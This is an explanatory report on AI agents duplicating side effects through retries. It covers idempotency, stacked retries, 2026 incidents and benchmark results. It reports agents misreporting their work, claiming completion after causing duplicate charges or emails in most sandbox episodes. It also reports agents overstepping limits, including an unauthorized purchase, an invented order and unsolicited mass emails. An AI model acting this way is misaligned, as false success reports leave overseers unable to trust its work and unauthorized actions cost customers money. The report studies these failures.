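# Duplicate orders, double sends and repeated payments caused by AI agent retries

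## Why can an agent not tell whether its first attempt worked?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act as well as write. Given a plain-language instruction, it can place an order, email a customer, pay an invoice or start a software deployment. Engineers call each such change outside the agent a side effect. A duplicate effect occurs when an agent produces a side effect more often than its task required, such as by paying one invoice twice or sending a customer the same email more than once. A repeated payment is still a duplicate effect if somebody later refunds the money, because the second payment happened.

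Most duplicates begin when a request seems to fail and the agent, or software around it, sends the request again. Retrying is usually sensible. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for software engineers, recommends it because many failures are partial or short-lived, so the same request often succeeds on a second try. The guide also warns that a request that timed out may still have taken effect.

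### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program that turns some of this text into actions is the harness. It runs the tools, keeps the history and may retry on its own; Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, contains one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that such a program runs. For an agent that works with outside services it goes as follows:

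1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's task, and sends it to the model.
2. The model writes either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to the harness such as "pay invoice 1182, $480".
3. The harness carries out the tool call, here by sending a request over the network to a payment service.
4. The service acts, or fails to act, and sends back a reply.
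5. The harness adds the reply to the end of the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text to the model again.

The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. Codex keeps every request to the model stateless, so each prompt must include everything the model should take into account. The context window limits the prompt's length, and a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. When the text passes a set threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version from which the model continues. For example, forty calls from a billing run might shrink to one paragraph about which customers have paid.

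The model can judge the result of an action only from text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions that a harness has to make, treats the model's reply as a request that the harness may refuse. Similarly, a tool's response is a report of what happened, and the report can be missing, late or wrong.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the effect channel, through which an action changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent learns about that change. The paper calls a tool atomic if its response faithfully encodes how the call changed the state of the world, so that every action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Many agent frameworks assume that tools are atomic, but this assumption easily fails over a network. An agent that takes "no response"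 to mean "no effect" will then repeat actions that have already worked.

### What a service can offer

The harm caused by a repeated request depends on the service. An operation is idempotent if performing it several times leaves the same result as performing it once. Setting a support ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but sending an email is not, because every call sends another one.

A service can make an operation safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label sent with the request, such as "invoice-1182-payment". If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the original outcome instead of paying again. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a paper on payment software, points out that under a draft internet standard, servers keep these keys for a limited time that each server sets. A key therefore protects a retry only while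 the service still holds it.

Many services also offer a read-back, a query that checks whether an earlier action took effect. For a payment, the query could list the customer's recent charges. An agent can safely repeat a read-back because it changes nothing, but the result may be out of date.

A tool's contract is what the service guarantees about a call: whether it accepts keys, whether the caller can read back the effect, and how soon the effect becomes visible. Contracts differ a good deal, even among one company's tools. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services whose contracts follow common industry conventions. Its billing service accepts keys and lists new charges immediately. Its mail service accepts no keys, and a sent message can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. Its service for posting on the social platform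 X accepts no keys and provides no list of posts to check.

### One invoice, three hidden outcomes

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's $480 invoice. The model writes the tool call, and the harness sends the request without an idempotency key. After thirty seconds with no reply, the harness stops waiting and adds "Error: request timed out." to the prompt. Three things may have happened.

The request may never have executed, perhaps because the network dropped it. The service may have paid the supplier but the network lost the reply, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement. Or the service may still be working on the request and pay a minute from now, which is called a late commit. The table counts the payments that exist once all requests have finished, assuming any retry goes through.

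| What happened to the first request | Payments if the agent retries | Payments if the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Never executed | 1 | 0 |
| Executed, reply lost | 2 | 1 |
| Still in progress, pays later | 2 | 1 |

Retrying after a timeout pays the supplier twice in two cases out of three, and stopping leaves the invoice unpaid in the remaining one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of what models do after a timeout, gives the same counts for software tasks such as opening an issue or publishing a release. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) opens with much the same dilemma about an invoice and adds that the problem grows with the length of the workflow. If the agent repeats a whole sequence because one step timed out, it can also duplicate the steps that had already finished.

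Late commits happen regularly because of timeouts. A timeout is the longest time that the client, the program that sends the request, will wait for a response. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout at the matching percentile of the service's usual response times, in this case the 99.9th. With that setting, about one request in a thousand times out even though the service would have answered it.

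Giving up on a request does not necessarily stop the work either. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of overloaded servers that run language models, describes a client that abandons a long request after 120 seconds and sends it again. If the disconnection never reaches the server, the original work continues and the retry starts a second copy. Joshi found a case on a single computer, with no outside service involved. In one mode of his own harness, a command with a three-second limit was reported as timed out but kept running and completed its side effect.

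In all three cases the agent reads the same line of text. Li calls two hidden outcomes observation-equivalent for a response if the response is equally probable under both, and if every check made before the effect becomes visible also returns the same result under both. A timeout that meets this condition carries no information about which outcome occurred, so even a more capable model cannot work out the outcome by reading the error more closely.

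Li used the LIMBO sandbox to test whether agents behave differently depending on whether a timed-out action took effect. The sandbox injects a fault into a chosen request, returns a byte-identical error whether or not the action took effect, and keeps a hidden ledger of what happened. Li compared matched pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the action had executed. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of the pairs. Two runs of the same situation agreed in 82% of cases, so the hidden difference had no detectable influence on the agents' behavior.

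Agents usually don't find out later either. Li counted 1,279 episodes in the main experiment that produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent ended by reporting the task as completed.

A rate-limit error, or a rejection because a field has the wrong name, normally means that the service did nothing. In LIMBO, these clear errors always mean this, and agents produced duplicates in only 0.4% of the episodes that had them. Timeouts and general server errors such as HTTP 500 are ambiguous because they can occur whether or not the service carried out the request.

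Liu and colleagues turn the example into a rule for when a retry is justified. Let W be the set of hidden outcomes that fit both the reply and the tool contract. A retry is admissible if its key guarantees that the service will not perform the operation again, or if the following holds:

for every w in W: the first attempt has ended in w, and it left no effect in w.

For the $480 payment, W has three members, and only "never executed" meets the condition. An unkeyed retry therefore fails the test, even when it happens to produce exactly one payment. If the first request had carried a key and the retry had reused it, there would be one payment in all three rows. Adding a key only to the retry does not protect against a duplicate, because the service has no earlier key to match it with.

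A business might reasonably reject this strict rule. If nearly all timeouts from a service meant that nothing had happened, retrying and refunding the occasional double payment could cost less than leaving invoices unpaid. Whether that is true depends on how often each outcome occurs in practice, which these studies do not measure. Liu and colleagues weight the three outcomes equally for measurement, and Zhu and colleagues say they chose the weights in their model rather than estimating them from incidents. The case for retrying is even weaker for messages, because a duplicate message cannot be refunded.

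An agent can check for the payment before paying again. Finding it confirms that the first attempt worked, but if no payment appears, the first request may still be in progress. Li proves that checking alone cannot always determine whether the first attempt worked.

### Who sends the second request

In a real system, several layers can repeat a request, and most do so without involving the model.

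The lowest layer that can retry is the HTTP client, the library that sends requests over the network. Many clients repeat a failed request by default. The next layer is the agent framework, the part of the harness that runs tool calls. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, tested a harness that automatically retries a call up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. The third layer is the workflow runner, which starts agents as jobs and restarts those that die. The system in *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for web research, gives a failed batch process two attempts and resumes a saved run up to three times. The top layer is the model, which can read the error and write the tool call again.

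These attempts multiply. Say the HTTP client makes three attempts, the framework also makes three, and the model writes the call twice. The model's first call leads the framework to try three times, and each try sends up to three requests, so nine requests can go out before the model reads a single error. It then writes the call again, and nine more follow:

3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests for one payment.

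If the workflow runner restarts the job once and the new run goes through the same sequence, the total is 36. The Amazon Builders' Library describes the general pattern, in which five layers with three tries each can multiply the load on the database at the bottom by 3⁵ = 243. In the opinion piece *Why Retries Are More Dangerous Than Failures*, the engineer Jonathan (2026) recalls a case with eighteen attempts. The application tried three times, its HTTP library repeated each try, and a network component underneath also retried. He and his colleagues discovered this only after adding measurements to every layer.

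Retries can stack in this way without anyone planning it. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026), which deals with requests to the model itself, describes how this usually happens: a developer wraps a framework's call in a retry policy, and the framework already has a retry loop inside. Joshi's harness also has a nested loop. It tries a request to the model provider three times within each of six rounds, although one of his own rules is that no layer should retry what another has already retried. Repeated requests to a model take time and money but do not charge a customer, whereas the same nesting around a payment tool could charge a customer more than once.

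Eighteen requests do not necessarily produce eighteen payments. If the network loses only the first reply, the client's second request brings back a confirmation, every layer stops retrying, and the supplier has received two payments. To reach eighteen payments, or $8,640, every request would have to take effect and every reply would have to miss its deadline. Random network faults are unlikely to cause this. It is less unlikely when a service still works but has become slower than the client's timeout, and retries can push a service into that state. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* gives the example of a model server where calls arriving at 60% of capacity, with four attempts each, amount to 240% of capacity.

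The case with two payments is more troubling for an agent because the model never receives an error. The HTTP client hides the timeout, repeats the request and returns a success. Li measured the effect by running four models on a layer that silently retried timeouts and server errors, to imitate common client defaults. Among episodes with an injected fault, the share in which the agent completed the task with no duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. Better judgement by the model could not have helped, because the layer had already sent the second request. The network can also deliver one request twice without any retry (redelivery), and the model again receives only a success. Both the Amazon Builders' Library and AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advise engineers to retry at one level only. The harness in *LongSearchEval* follows this advice for its web tools by passing the error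 to the model instead of repeating the failed request.

### What the language model adds

Ambiguous timeouts and stacked retries existed before language models, and so did the main remedies. Three other causes come from the way an agent works through text.

One reason is that an agent can misread an error as meaning that the action failed. In a trace printed by Li, gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, sent an email and received an HTTP 500 error, although the email had gone out. The model sent it again without checking the Sent folder and reported the task as completed.

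An agent can also lose the record of a finished action when the harness summarizes the history. Joshi notes that summaries paraphrase, and that measured facts are among the hardest to recover from them. If the summary of a billing run omits the $480 payment, the model works from a history in which the invoice is still open, and this time there is no error to signal a problem.

The remaining cause is repeating a call after a restart. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how a worker process can complete an action at an outside service but die before recording that it did so. The replacement worker then finds a record that a payment was planned, but no record that it was made.

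## What duplicates have agents caused in real use?

Well-documented cases are rare. Stories about agents charging a customer twice are easy to find, but most don't identify the company, date or order. Five accounts from 2026 are better documented, because each concerns a particular agent and comes from people close to it or, in one case, from the agent itself. Four describe actual repeats, but the fifth, about a café agent that ordered far too many supplies, may not. None describes a confirmed double payment.

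### Scheduled agents with no record of what they had done

Many agents run on a schedule. A program starts a new session every few minutes or hours, the model assesses the situation and acts, and the session ends. The next session has a record of earlier actions only if a program saved one and adds it to the prompt.

*When Your Agent Gets Banned* (Kalmanowicz, 2026) describes Abba, an agent that promotes the company Abbababa. The company deployed it on February 5, 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Every four hours, the program scanned the feed for discussions about commerce between agents, had the model write a comment and posted it. It kept no record of the discussions it had already commented on, so if a later scan found the same one, Abba commented again. Moltbook's spam detection flagged the duplicate content, and the site banned the agent for seven days.

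Kalmanowicz published the original code, which posts each comment to Moltbook without checking whether Abba had already answered, so the cause is fairly well established. The size of the problem is less clear because he doesn't say how many comments were repeated. His company sells a memory service for agents, which gives him a commercial reason to present this as a memory problem. The model played a small part, since it wrote the comments but ordinary code posted them. A conventional script that kept no record of its replies would also have repeated itself.

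To prevent repeats, he made the program check whether it has stored the discussion's ID before commenting. It keeps each ID for seven days, so the check no longer prevents a second comment if the discussion is still in the feed after that. The published code also stores the ID only after posting the comment, so a crash between the two steps would leave no record.

The model had a larger part in a case involving email. *I Accidentally Spammed My Only Customer 12 Times in 90 Minutes*, a post from about March 2026 signed by an AI agent called Patrick, describes how the agent was running a small subscription business when a login fault locked out its only paying customer. One session noticed the fault and emailed him an explanation and a fix. The fault persisted, so the next session noticed it too and sent the same email. After twelve emails the customer replied, "Stop emailing me until I ask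 for a reply," but he kept his subscription.

The sessions shared a file that recorded the customer's login problem, but not that anyone had emailed him about it. Each session therefore made a reasonable decision from an incomplete record. The agent's new rule is to do a read-back before emailing a customer, by querying the email service for messages sent to that customer in the last 24 hours.

The repetition is believable, but the count of twelve emails is doubtful. According to the post, sessions ran roughly 30 minutes apart, which allows three or four in an hour and a half. Twelve emails in that time would be one every seven and a half minutes. The sessions may have run more often than stated, or single sessions may have sent several emails, which a missing record between sessions would not explain. The post includes no email log to check this against.

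The third scheduled agent is a bot that drafts blog posts. Its operators explain in *Building in Public* (2026) that it submits three posts every Saturday as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can review before accepting. For three weeks in a row, the pull request included a version of the same article about prompt injection, a way of attacking language models. The bot's duplicate check tested only whether a calendar date was free, not whether the bot had already covered the subject.

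The operators found the faulty line of code, so this cause is also well established. It is debatable whether the result is a duplicate effect, because the task called for new posts every week and the bot delivered them, though always on the same subject. The descriptions varied slightly from week to week, so a check for identical text could have missed the repetition too.

### An agent that ignored its own rule

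Better records would probably have prevented most of these repeats, but they did not help in a case from AI Village, a long-running public experiment by AI Digest. Models from several companies work there on shared goals and talk in chat rooms. In May 2026, while the agents were running YouTube channels, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 sent duplicate feedback to its peers, even though its memory already contained a rule to check recent events for its own message before sending.

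AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) quotes the agent's May 25 explanation that it had not carried out the check, and its conclusion that "rules in memory don't run themselves". The agent said its memory had failed twice as a safeguard but did not say how many duplicate messages there were. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model in the same experiment, responded by writing a script that blocks duplicate chat messages. Before each message, an agent must fill in a note with four fields.

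The diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed. A model's explanation of its own past behavior may sound likely and still be wrong, and no one reports having checked this explanation against the full logs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the surrounding summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. AI Digest reports no damage from the messages.

### A café that may have forgotten its orders

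Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents by giving them real businesses to run, opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. People make the coffee, and an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, manages staff and supplies. Mona's purchases for the small café included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). On some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines.

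Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that the likely cause was the agent's limited context window. Once the record of an order drops out of the window, she said, the agent forgets that it placed the order. If she is right, at least some of the surplus came from the agent repeating orders it had forgotten.

AP gives quantities, though, not a list of orders. The 6,000 napkins would include a duplicate if the agent ordered 3,000, lost track of that order and ordered 3,000 again, but a single order for 6,000 would just be poor judgement. Forgetting earlier orders clearly doesn't explain some of the other purchases. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and deliberately bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones kept spoiling.

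The financial damage is just as hard to isolate. When AP reported, less than $5,000 of a budget of more than $21,000 remained, but much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs.

It is also unclear whether Luna, the agent that chooses the stock for Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, has placed duplicate orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that Luna "cannot stop ordering candles", which sounds like repeated orders. A Bloomberg reporter who visited the shop gave a milder account in Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, writing that the agent had ordered too many types of scented candle and that its creators considered it fairly good at managing inventory. Luna could have bought too many types without placing any order twice.

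The table sets out the five accounts.

| Agent and date | Action repeated | How often | Damage | Reported by | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abba, February 2026 | Comments on Moltbook | Not stated | Seven-day ban | Its operator, Kalmanowicz | No record of earlier comments; the published code supports this |
| Subscription agent, about March 2026 | Email to a customer | 12 times in 90 minutes, a doubtful count | An annoyed customer | The agent, Patrick | Shared file omitted the sent email; the agent's own account |
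| Blog bot, spring 2026 | Draft of the same article | In three weekly batches | Wasted drafts | Its operators, in *Building in Public* | Duplicate check compared only dates; operators found the code |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Feedback to peers | Not stated | None reported | AI Digest | Agent did not follow a rule in its memory; its own diagnosis |
| Mona, April–May 2026 | Possibly supply orders | Not stated | Surplus stock | AP, from Andon Labs staff | Old orders left the context window; a staff member's guess |

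In four of these five accounts, the suspected cause is a missing or inadequate record of earlier actions. In the fifth, the agent had a rule against repeating itself but did not apply it. None of the accounts begins with a timeout or a server error.

### Incidents that only look like duplicates

Many widely shared agent mistakes involve an excessive quantity but no repeated action. In November 2026 the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs after his agent put four cartons of 18 in a cart and he checked out. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent suggested it had misread the eggs on Smith's shopping list, but the list did not mention eggs. The agent had invented the item and added all four cartons at once.

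AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* describes a $31.43 grocery purchase that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, reportedly made in February 2025 after the user had asked only for a price comparison. The purchase was unauthorized, but Operator made it only once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists other kinds of error from the company's own shop trial, including selling goods below cost and telling customers to pay into an account that the agent had made up.

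In a larger example, AI Village's agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and educators in December 2025, until the software developers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) doesn't mention anyone receiving the same email twice. The agents confirmed each message in the Sent folder, which can help prevent duplicate emails but not unwanted ones.

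Some real duplicates do not count because no model was involved. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people use through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and its release notes list a fix for duplicate sends by a remote gateway. The wording suggests a fault in the software that delivers messages, which could have sent any program's message twice.

A user's instruction can also be duplicated before it reaches the model. According to the OpenClaw documentation, chat services sometimes deliver the same message again after a connection drops. OpenClaw keeps a short-lived list of message IDs so that the second copy does not start another run. Without such a list, one message asking for a pizza could start two runs, and the user would get two pizzas even though each run worked correctly.

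An agent can also repeat a tool call harmlessly. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that the agent kept reading the same part of a file after Cursor summarized the history. Reading a file changes nothing outside the agent. Repeating a payment call in the same way would be expensive, but the report is not evidence that this has happened.

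### The anonymous double charge

Engineers' blogs suggest that duplicates are common. *Agent Idempotency* (tianpan.co, 2026) opens with a customer who receives a refund twice, and it calls such failures the most common class in production. Antaeus, in *Why Your AI Agent Sent That Email Twice*, makes nearly the same claim about the systems he has seen. Both may be right, but ranking failures by frequency would take counts from many deployments, not one engineer's impression.

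Antaeus gives an example from his own work, in which a refund agent processed one customer's return three times. But he describes the result as three charges, even though a refund sends money to the customer. He also writes that the second call succeeded, which leaves it unclear why a third followed. The customer and the company are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what happened.

In another story, an agent charged a test customer $847 twice after a request to the payment company Stripe timed out. TinyFish attributes the story to an unnamed practitioner, and its original author has not been traced. It would be weak evidence even if the author were known, because the customer was a test account and the fault was in retry logic that did not check for the first charge, so the model may have had no part in the repeat.

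TinyFish also reports that the developers of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, recently made one kind of timeout error retryable by default. They warned users to opt out if their agents perform actions that are unsafe to repeat. The warning shows the developers take the risk seriously, but it does not describe an actual double payment.

All three double payments in these blogs begin with a timeout, but none of the attributable cases does. Perhaps timeouts rarely cause duplicates in practice, and engineers retell the same few examples because they are easy to explain. Or timeouts may cause many duplicates that nobody traces to an agent.

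### Why duplicates can go unnoticed

Duplicates may be under-reported, partly because agents usually report success after causing one, as they did in 90% of such episodes in Li's sandbox. The final report there also let the agent list operations whose outcome it considered uncertain. In 80% of the episodes with a duplicate (about 1,020), the agent reported completion and left that list empty, so the report gave a reader no reason to check for a second charge or email.

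The agents were not necessarily hiding anything, since Li's results for eight of the nine models imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redelivery, which an immediate check cannot resolve. After a redelivery, the agent has seen only a success message and has no reason to be uncertain. It has less excuse after a timeout, because the error is in its history and it could have listed the operation as uncertain even if it could not find out what had happened.

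Li injected these faults on purpose, so the figures do not measure how often agents cause duplicates in real businesses. But they suggest that an operator who relies on the agent's final report will miss most duplicates.

The real cases are consistent with this. Moltbook's spam filter caught Abba, and a customer complained about the repeated emails. The blog bot's operators found the repeated drafts. At the café, the baristas noticed the surplus and put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Opus 4.7 is the only agent on record as identifying its own duplicates, and the quoted diagnosis comes from a day when its organizers had asked the agents to think about their memory.

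The published cases probably include too many duplicate messages and posts, and too few duplicate payments, to represent what agents do. Repeated messages and piles of napkins are easy to see, but an extra database entry, or a second $480 payment among hundreds of invoices, might go unnoticed until somebody reconciles the accounts. Even then, that person may record it as a billing error without learning that an agent made it.

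An incorrect report can also outlast the session that produced it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this in AI Village. Within a session, agents often notice a mismatch and go back to their action logs. After several rounds of summarizing, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it. If that conclusion is "all invoices paid once", a later agent has little reason to look for a second payment.

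Agents sometimes make the opposite mistake and report that a finished action failed. A user of Archestra, a platform that lets companies restrict what agents may do, described such a case in a discussion with the developers. His agent had created an issue on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code, but then told him that a policy had blocked the action. A member of the Archestra team guessed that the word "blocked" in the issue's text had confused the small model. Nobody reported a duplicate, but a user who believed the agent might well have asked it to try again, which would have created a second issue at the user's own request.

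### Who pays for a duplicate purchase

How easily a customer can undo a duplicate depends partly on what the agent duplicated. If a shop receives one order but charges the card twice, its records show the mismatch, so the customer has a simple case for a refund. If the agent places the order twice, the shop has two apparently valid orders and may ship both. The customer then has to cancel one before it ships or return it under the shop's usual policy, perhaps paying for the postage.

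Disputing the charge with the bank may not help. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, compares using an agent to lending someone a credit card. In this account, the bank treats the customer as having authorized the purchase, even if the agent bought the wrong thing. The claim comes mainly from Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, not from a regulation or a decided dispute. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky", which is probably the safer description.

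Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Whether that protection covers a duplicate order depends on the terms. For people with other cards, Painter suggests giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance, which caps the loss but doesn't prevent the duplicate. He advises anyone who has a problem to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing and keep screenshots of the transactions.

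Duplicates are hard to judge by checking only whether the customer authorized the agent. The customer wanted the first purchase, and the agent made the second with the same permission. Whether the second was authorized depends on whether that permission covered one purchase or any number of them, which ordinary payment records may not show.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines an agent that buys a shirt after a customer told it to find one but not buy it. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted an access token, a digital permission that the customer approved weeks earlier and that still allows purchases. The agent's provider never passed on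 the instruction not to buy.

The same gap would affect a customer who asked for one shirt and received two. The shop and the payment service would each see two permitted transactions, and only the provider would have the instruction to buy one. In Luitel's proposal, the provider would sign a record that ties the customer's account to the agent, the task and its limits. The other companies would check those limits before every action, and everyone would keep records that show any later changes. A limit of one purchase could then stop the second order if the systems also counted earlier purchases. Payment companies have begun to build parts of this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, records what information each participant received.

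US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority to an agent. It would not expressly require evidence that connects the records of the provider, the shop and the payment service. Better records would help establish what happened, but someone would still have to decide who owes the refund.

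The company that provides the agent is an obvious candidate for liability. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood (2025) describe a hypothetical assistant that runs up duplicate Xbox orders on a customer's credit card. They ask what follows for the company behind the assistant, and whether that company is acting as the customer's legal agent, a role that can carry duties toward the customer. The example is useful for thinking about liability, but it is not a legal precedent.

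Refunds don't help people who receive duplicate messages or have to deal with an agent's corrections. When the café agent made a mistake, it often sent its suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Willison objects that experiments like this take time from people who never agreed to take part, and he wants a human operator involved whenever an agent's outgoing actions affect others.

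## How do models misread error messages?

An agent that sends a payment and gets an error back may wrongly conclude that no payment exists and pay again. Most of what is known about how models read errors comes from experiments, because none of the well-documented cases from real use began with an error message.

An HTTP 500 error is no better evidence than a timeout that a payment failed. A payment service's database might crash before it stores a $480 payment, or the service might store the payment and then crash while preparing the receipt. But the error's usual name, "internal server error", sounds more like a failure than "request timed out" does.

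Models can state the correct rule after a task, though remembering it during one is harder. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a study of the lessons that models write for later runs, includes one about booking tools that fail to confirm a booking. According to the lesson, the agent should treat the result as unknown and look for the booking to avoid creating a second one.

### The LIMBO experiment

Li published the largest test of this in September 2026, using the LIMBO sandbox. LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. It has twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers for an invoice, or announcing a release on two platforms and emailing a summary. The longest requires about ten actions across five services.

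The standing instructions describe the services as live production systems and the user as unavailable. Besides using the services' own tools, the agent can wait on a simulated clock, ask a simulated human operator for help, or finish with a report. The operator knows what happened to every request that returned an error, but takes 15 simulated minutes to answer.

Every model faces the same faults on the same actions. The twelve faults fall into five groups.

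| What the agent receives | What actually happened | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing, or the action took effect, or it will take effect later (after a fixed or a variable delay) | 4 |
| Timeout on a batch of database rows | The service added only the first half | 1 |
| HTTP 500 | Nothing, or the action took effect | 2 |
| Success | The action took effect twice | 1 |
| A clear error: brief unavailability, a long outage, a rate limit or a renamed field | Nothing | 4 |

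At the end of the episode, a program, not a model, does the grading by comparing the sandbox's hidden ledger with the task and counting the duplicates.

The main experiment tested nine models from five companies on eleven of the faults, in 7,484 episodes. In further experiments, Li changed the instructions, the tool contracts and the safeguards around the model, and ran some of the models in three commercial or openly available harnesses. All the experiments together totaled 25,930 episodes.

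### Lost replies and misleading server errors

Li calls six of the nine models frontier models. When an acknowledgement was lost, these six produced a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, while two weaker models, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, did so in 18%. When an HTTP 500 error was returned for an action that had succeeded, the rates were 8% for the frontier models and 47% for the weaker ones.

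The frontier models did well after timeouts because they usually checked before acting. A read-back would also have revealed the completed action after an HTTP 500, so the higher rate after server errors doesn't come from a missing tool. Li suggests that frontier models have absorbed the standard engineering advice that a timeout doesn't mean the action failed. They seem to apply the same caution less reliably when the message sounds more definite.

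The frontier average combines models with very different duplicate rates. Li also reports each model's combined rate for lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and half-finished batches. It was 0% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 11% for Grok 4.7 and 14% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nearly all of the frontier models' duplicates after server errors must therefore come from Grok and Gemini. If each model had about the same number of episodes, these two repeated the action after a fifth to a quarter of the misleading errors.

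With this many episodes and only twelve kinds of task, Li's 95% intervals for the three models with rates of zero extend up to 9%, so their true rates may not be zero. The ninth model, the older GPT-4.1, had a combined rate of 83%. Li left it out of the averages because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

When the failed request had never executed, the agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and produced duplicates in 0.6%, so they weren't avoiding duplicates by never retrying. On faults that a read-back can settle, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation Li's analysis explained, more than the tool contract or the type of fault. The same frontier models did far worse after late commits and redelivery.

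### How much the instructions matter

In these results, every LIMBO task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once, which few people would think to add when they ask an agent to pay an invoice. Li therefore ran 1,098 episodes on six models without the instruction and paired each with an episode that had the same task and fault but included it.

When reading back the record could show whether the action had gone through, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%, or about 40 more episodes with duplicates among 414 pairs. The rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. When there was no fault, the agents completed every task exactly once, with or without the sentence.

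The sentence contains no information about timeouts or server errors, so a model that avoids a duplicate only when the sentence is present must already have been able to check. Part of the problem, then, is that models don't always use what they know. The result also means that the 0.5% and 18% figures for lost acknowledgements are probably too low for agents working from ordinary instructions.

Even the order in which options are listed can change whether a model retries. Liu and colleagues gave models a timeout and a query that had found no sign of the action, then asked them to choose what to do from a list. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. Most of the effect came from two of the four tasks, and the models ran with their reasoning turned off, so agents that reason before acting may be less affected by the order. Because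 the prompt didn't include how reliable the query was, Liu and colleagues make no claim about which choice was better.

Sun's earlier experiment, *Did It Happen?* (2026), found much more retrying. It used 81 software engineering templates to compare identical timeouts where the action had or had not succeeded. According to Li, the five models tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. This fits the LIMBO results reasonably well, since most of LIMBO's services offer a query and the stronger models used it.

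### Sixteen models and an unclear server error

BACKDROP, a benchmark from September 2026, tests the same mistake in longer and more varied tasks. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) built it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Venmo, Gmail and Amazon. They added four kinds of trouble to these tasks, including failed actions.

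In the version with this fault, the agent's first attempt at a required action returns an HTTP 500, whether or not the app has carried out the action. Lia and Dipta count the fault as mishandled if the agent repeats an action that had worked or never retries one that had failed. To check their automatic grading, they had two language models grade a sample of 45 runs with this fault, and both models' grades matched the automatic ones every time.

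The table compares 16 models with and without the fault. The last column is the share of mishandled runs multiplied by the share of those runs that produced a duplicate.

| Model | Passed without fault (%) | Passed with fault (%) | Mishandled the fault (%) | Produced a duplicate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 11.8 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8 | 91.0 | 12.0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 27.3 | 10 |
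| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.8 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.6 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6 | 38.3 | 45.3 | 26 |
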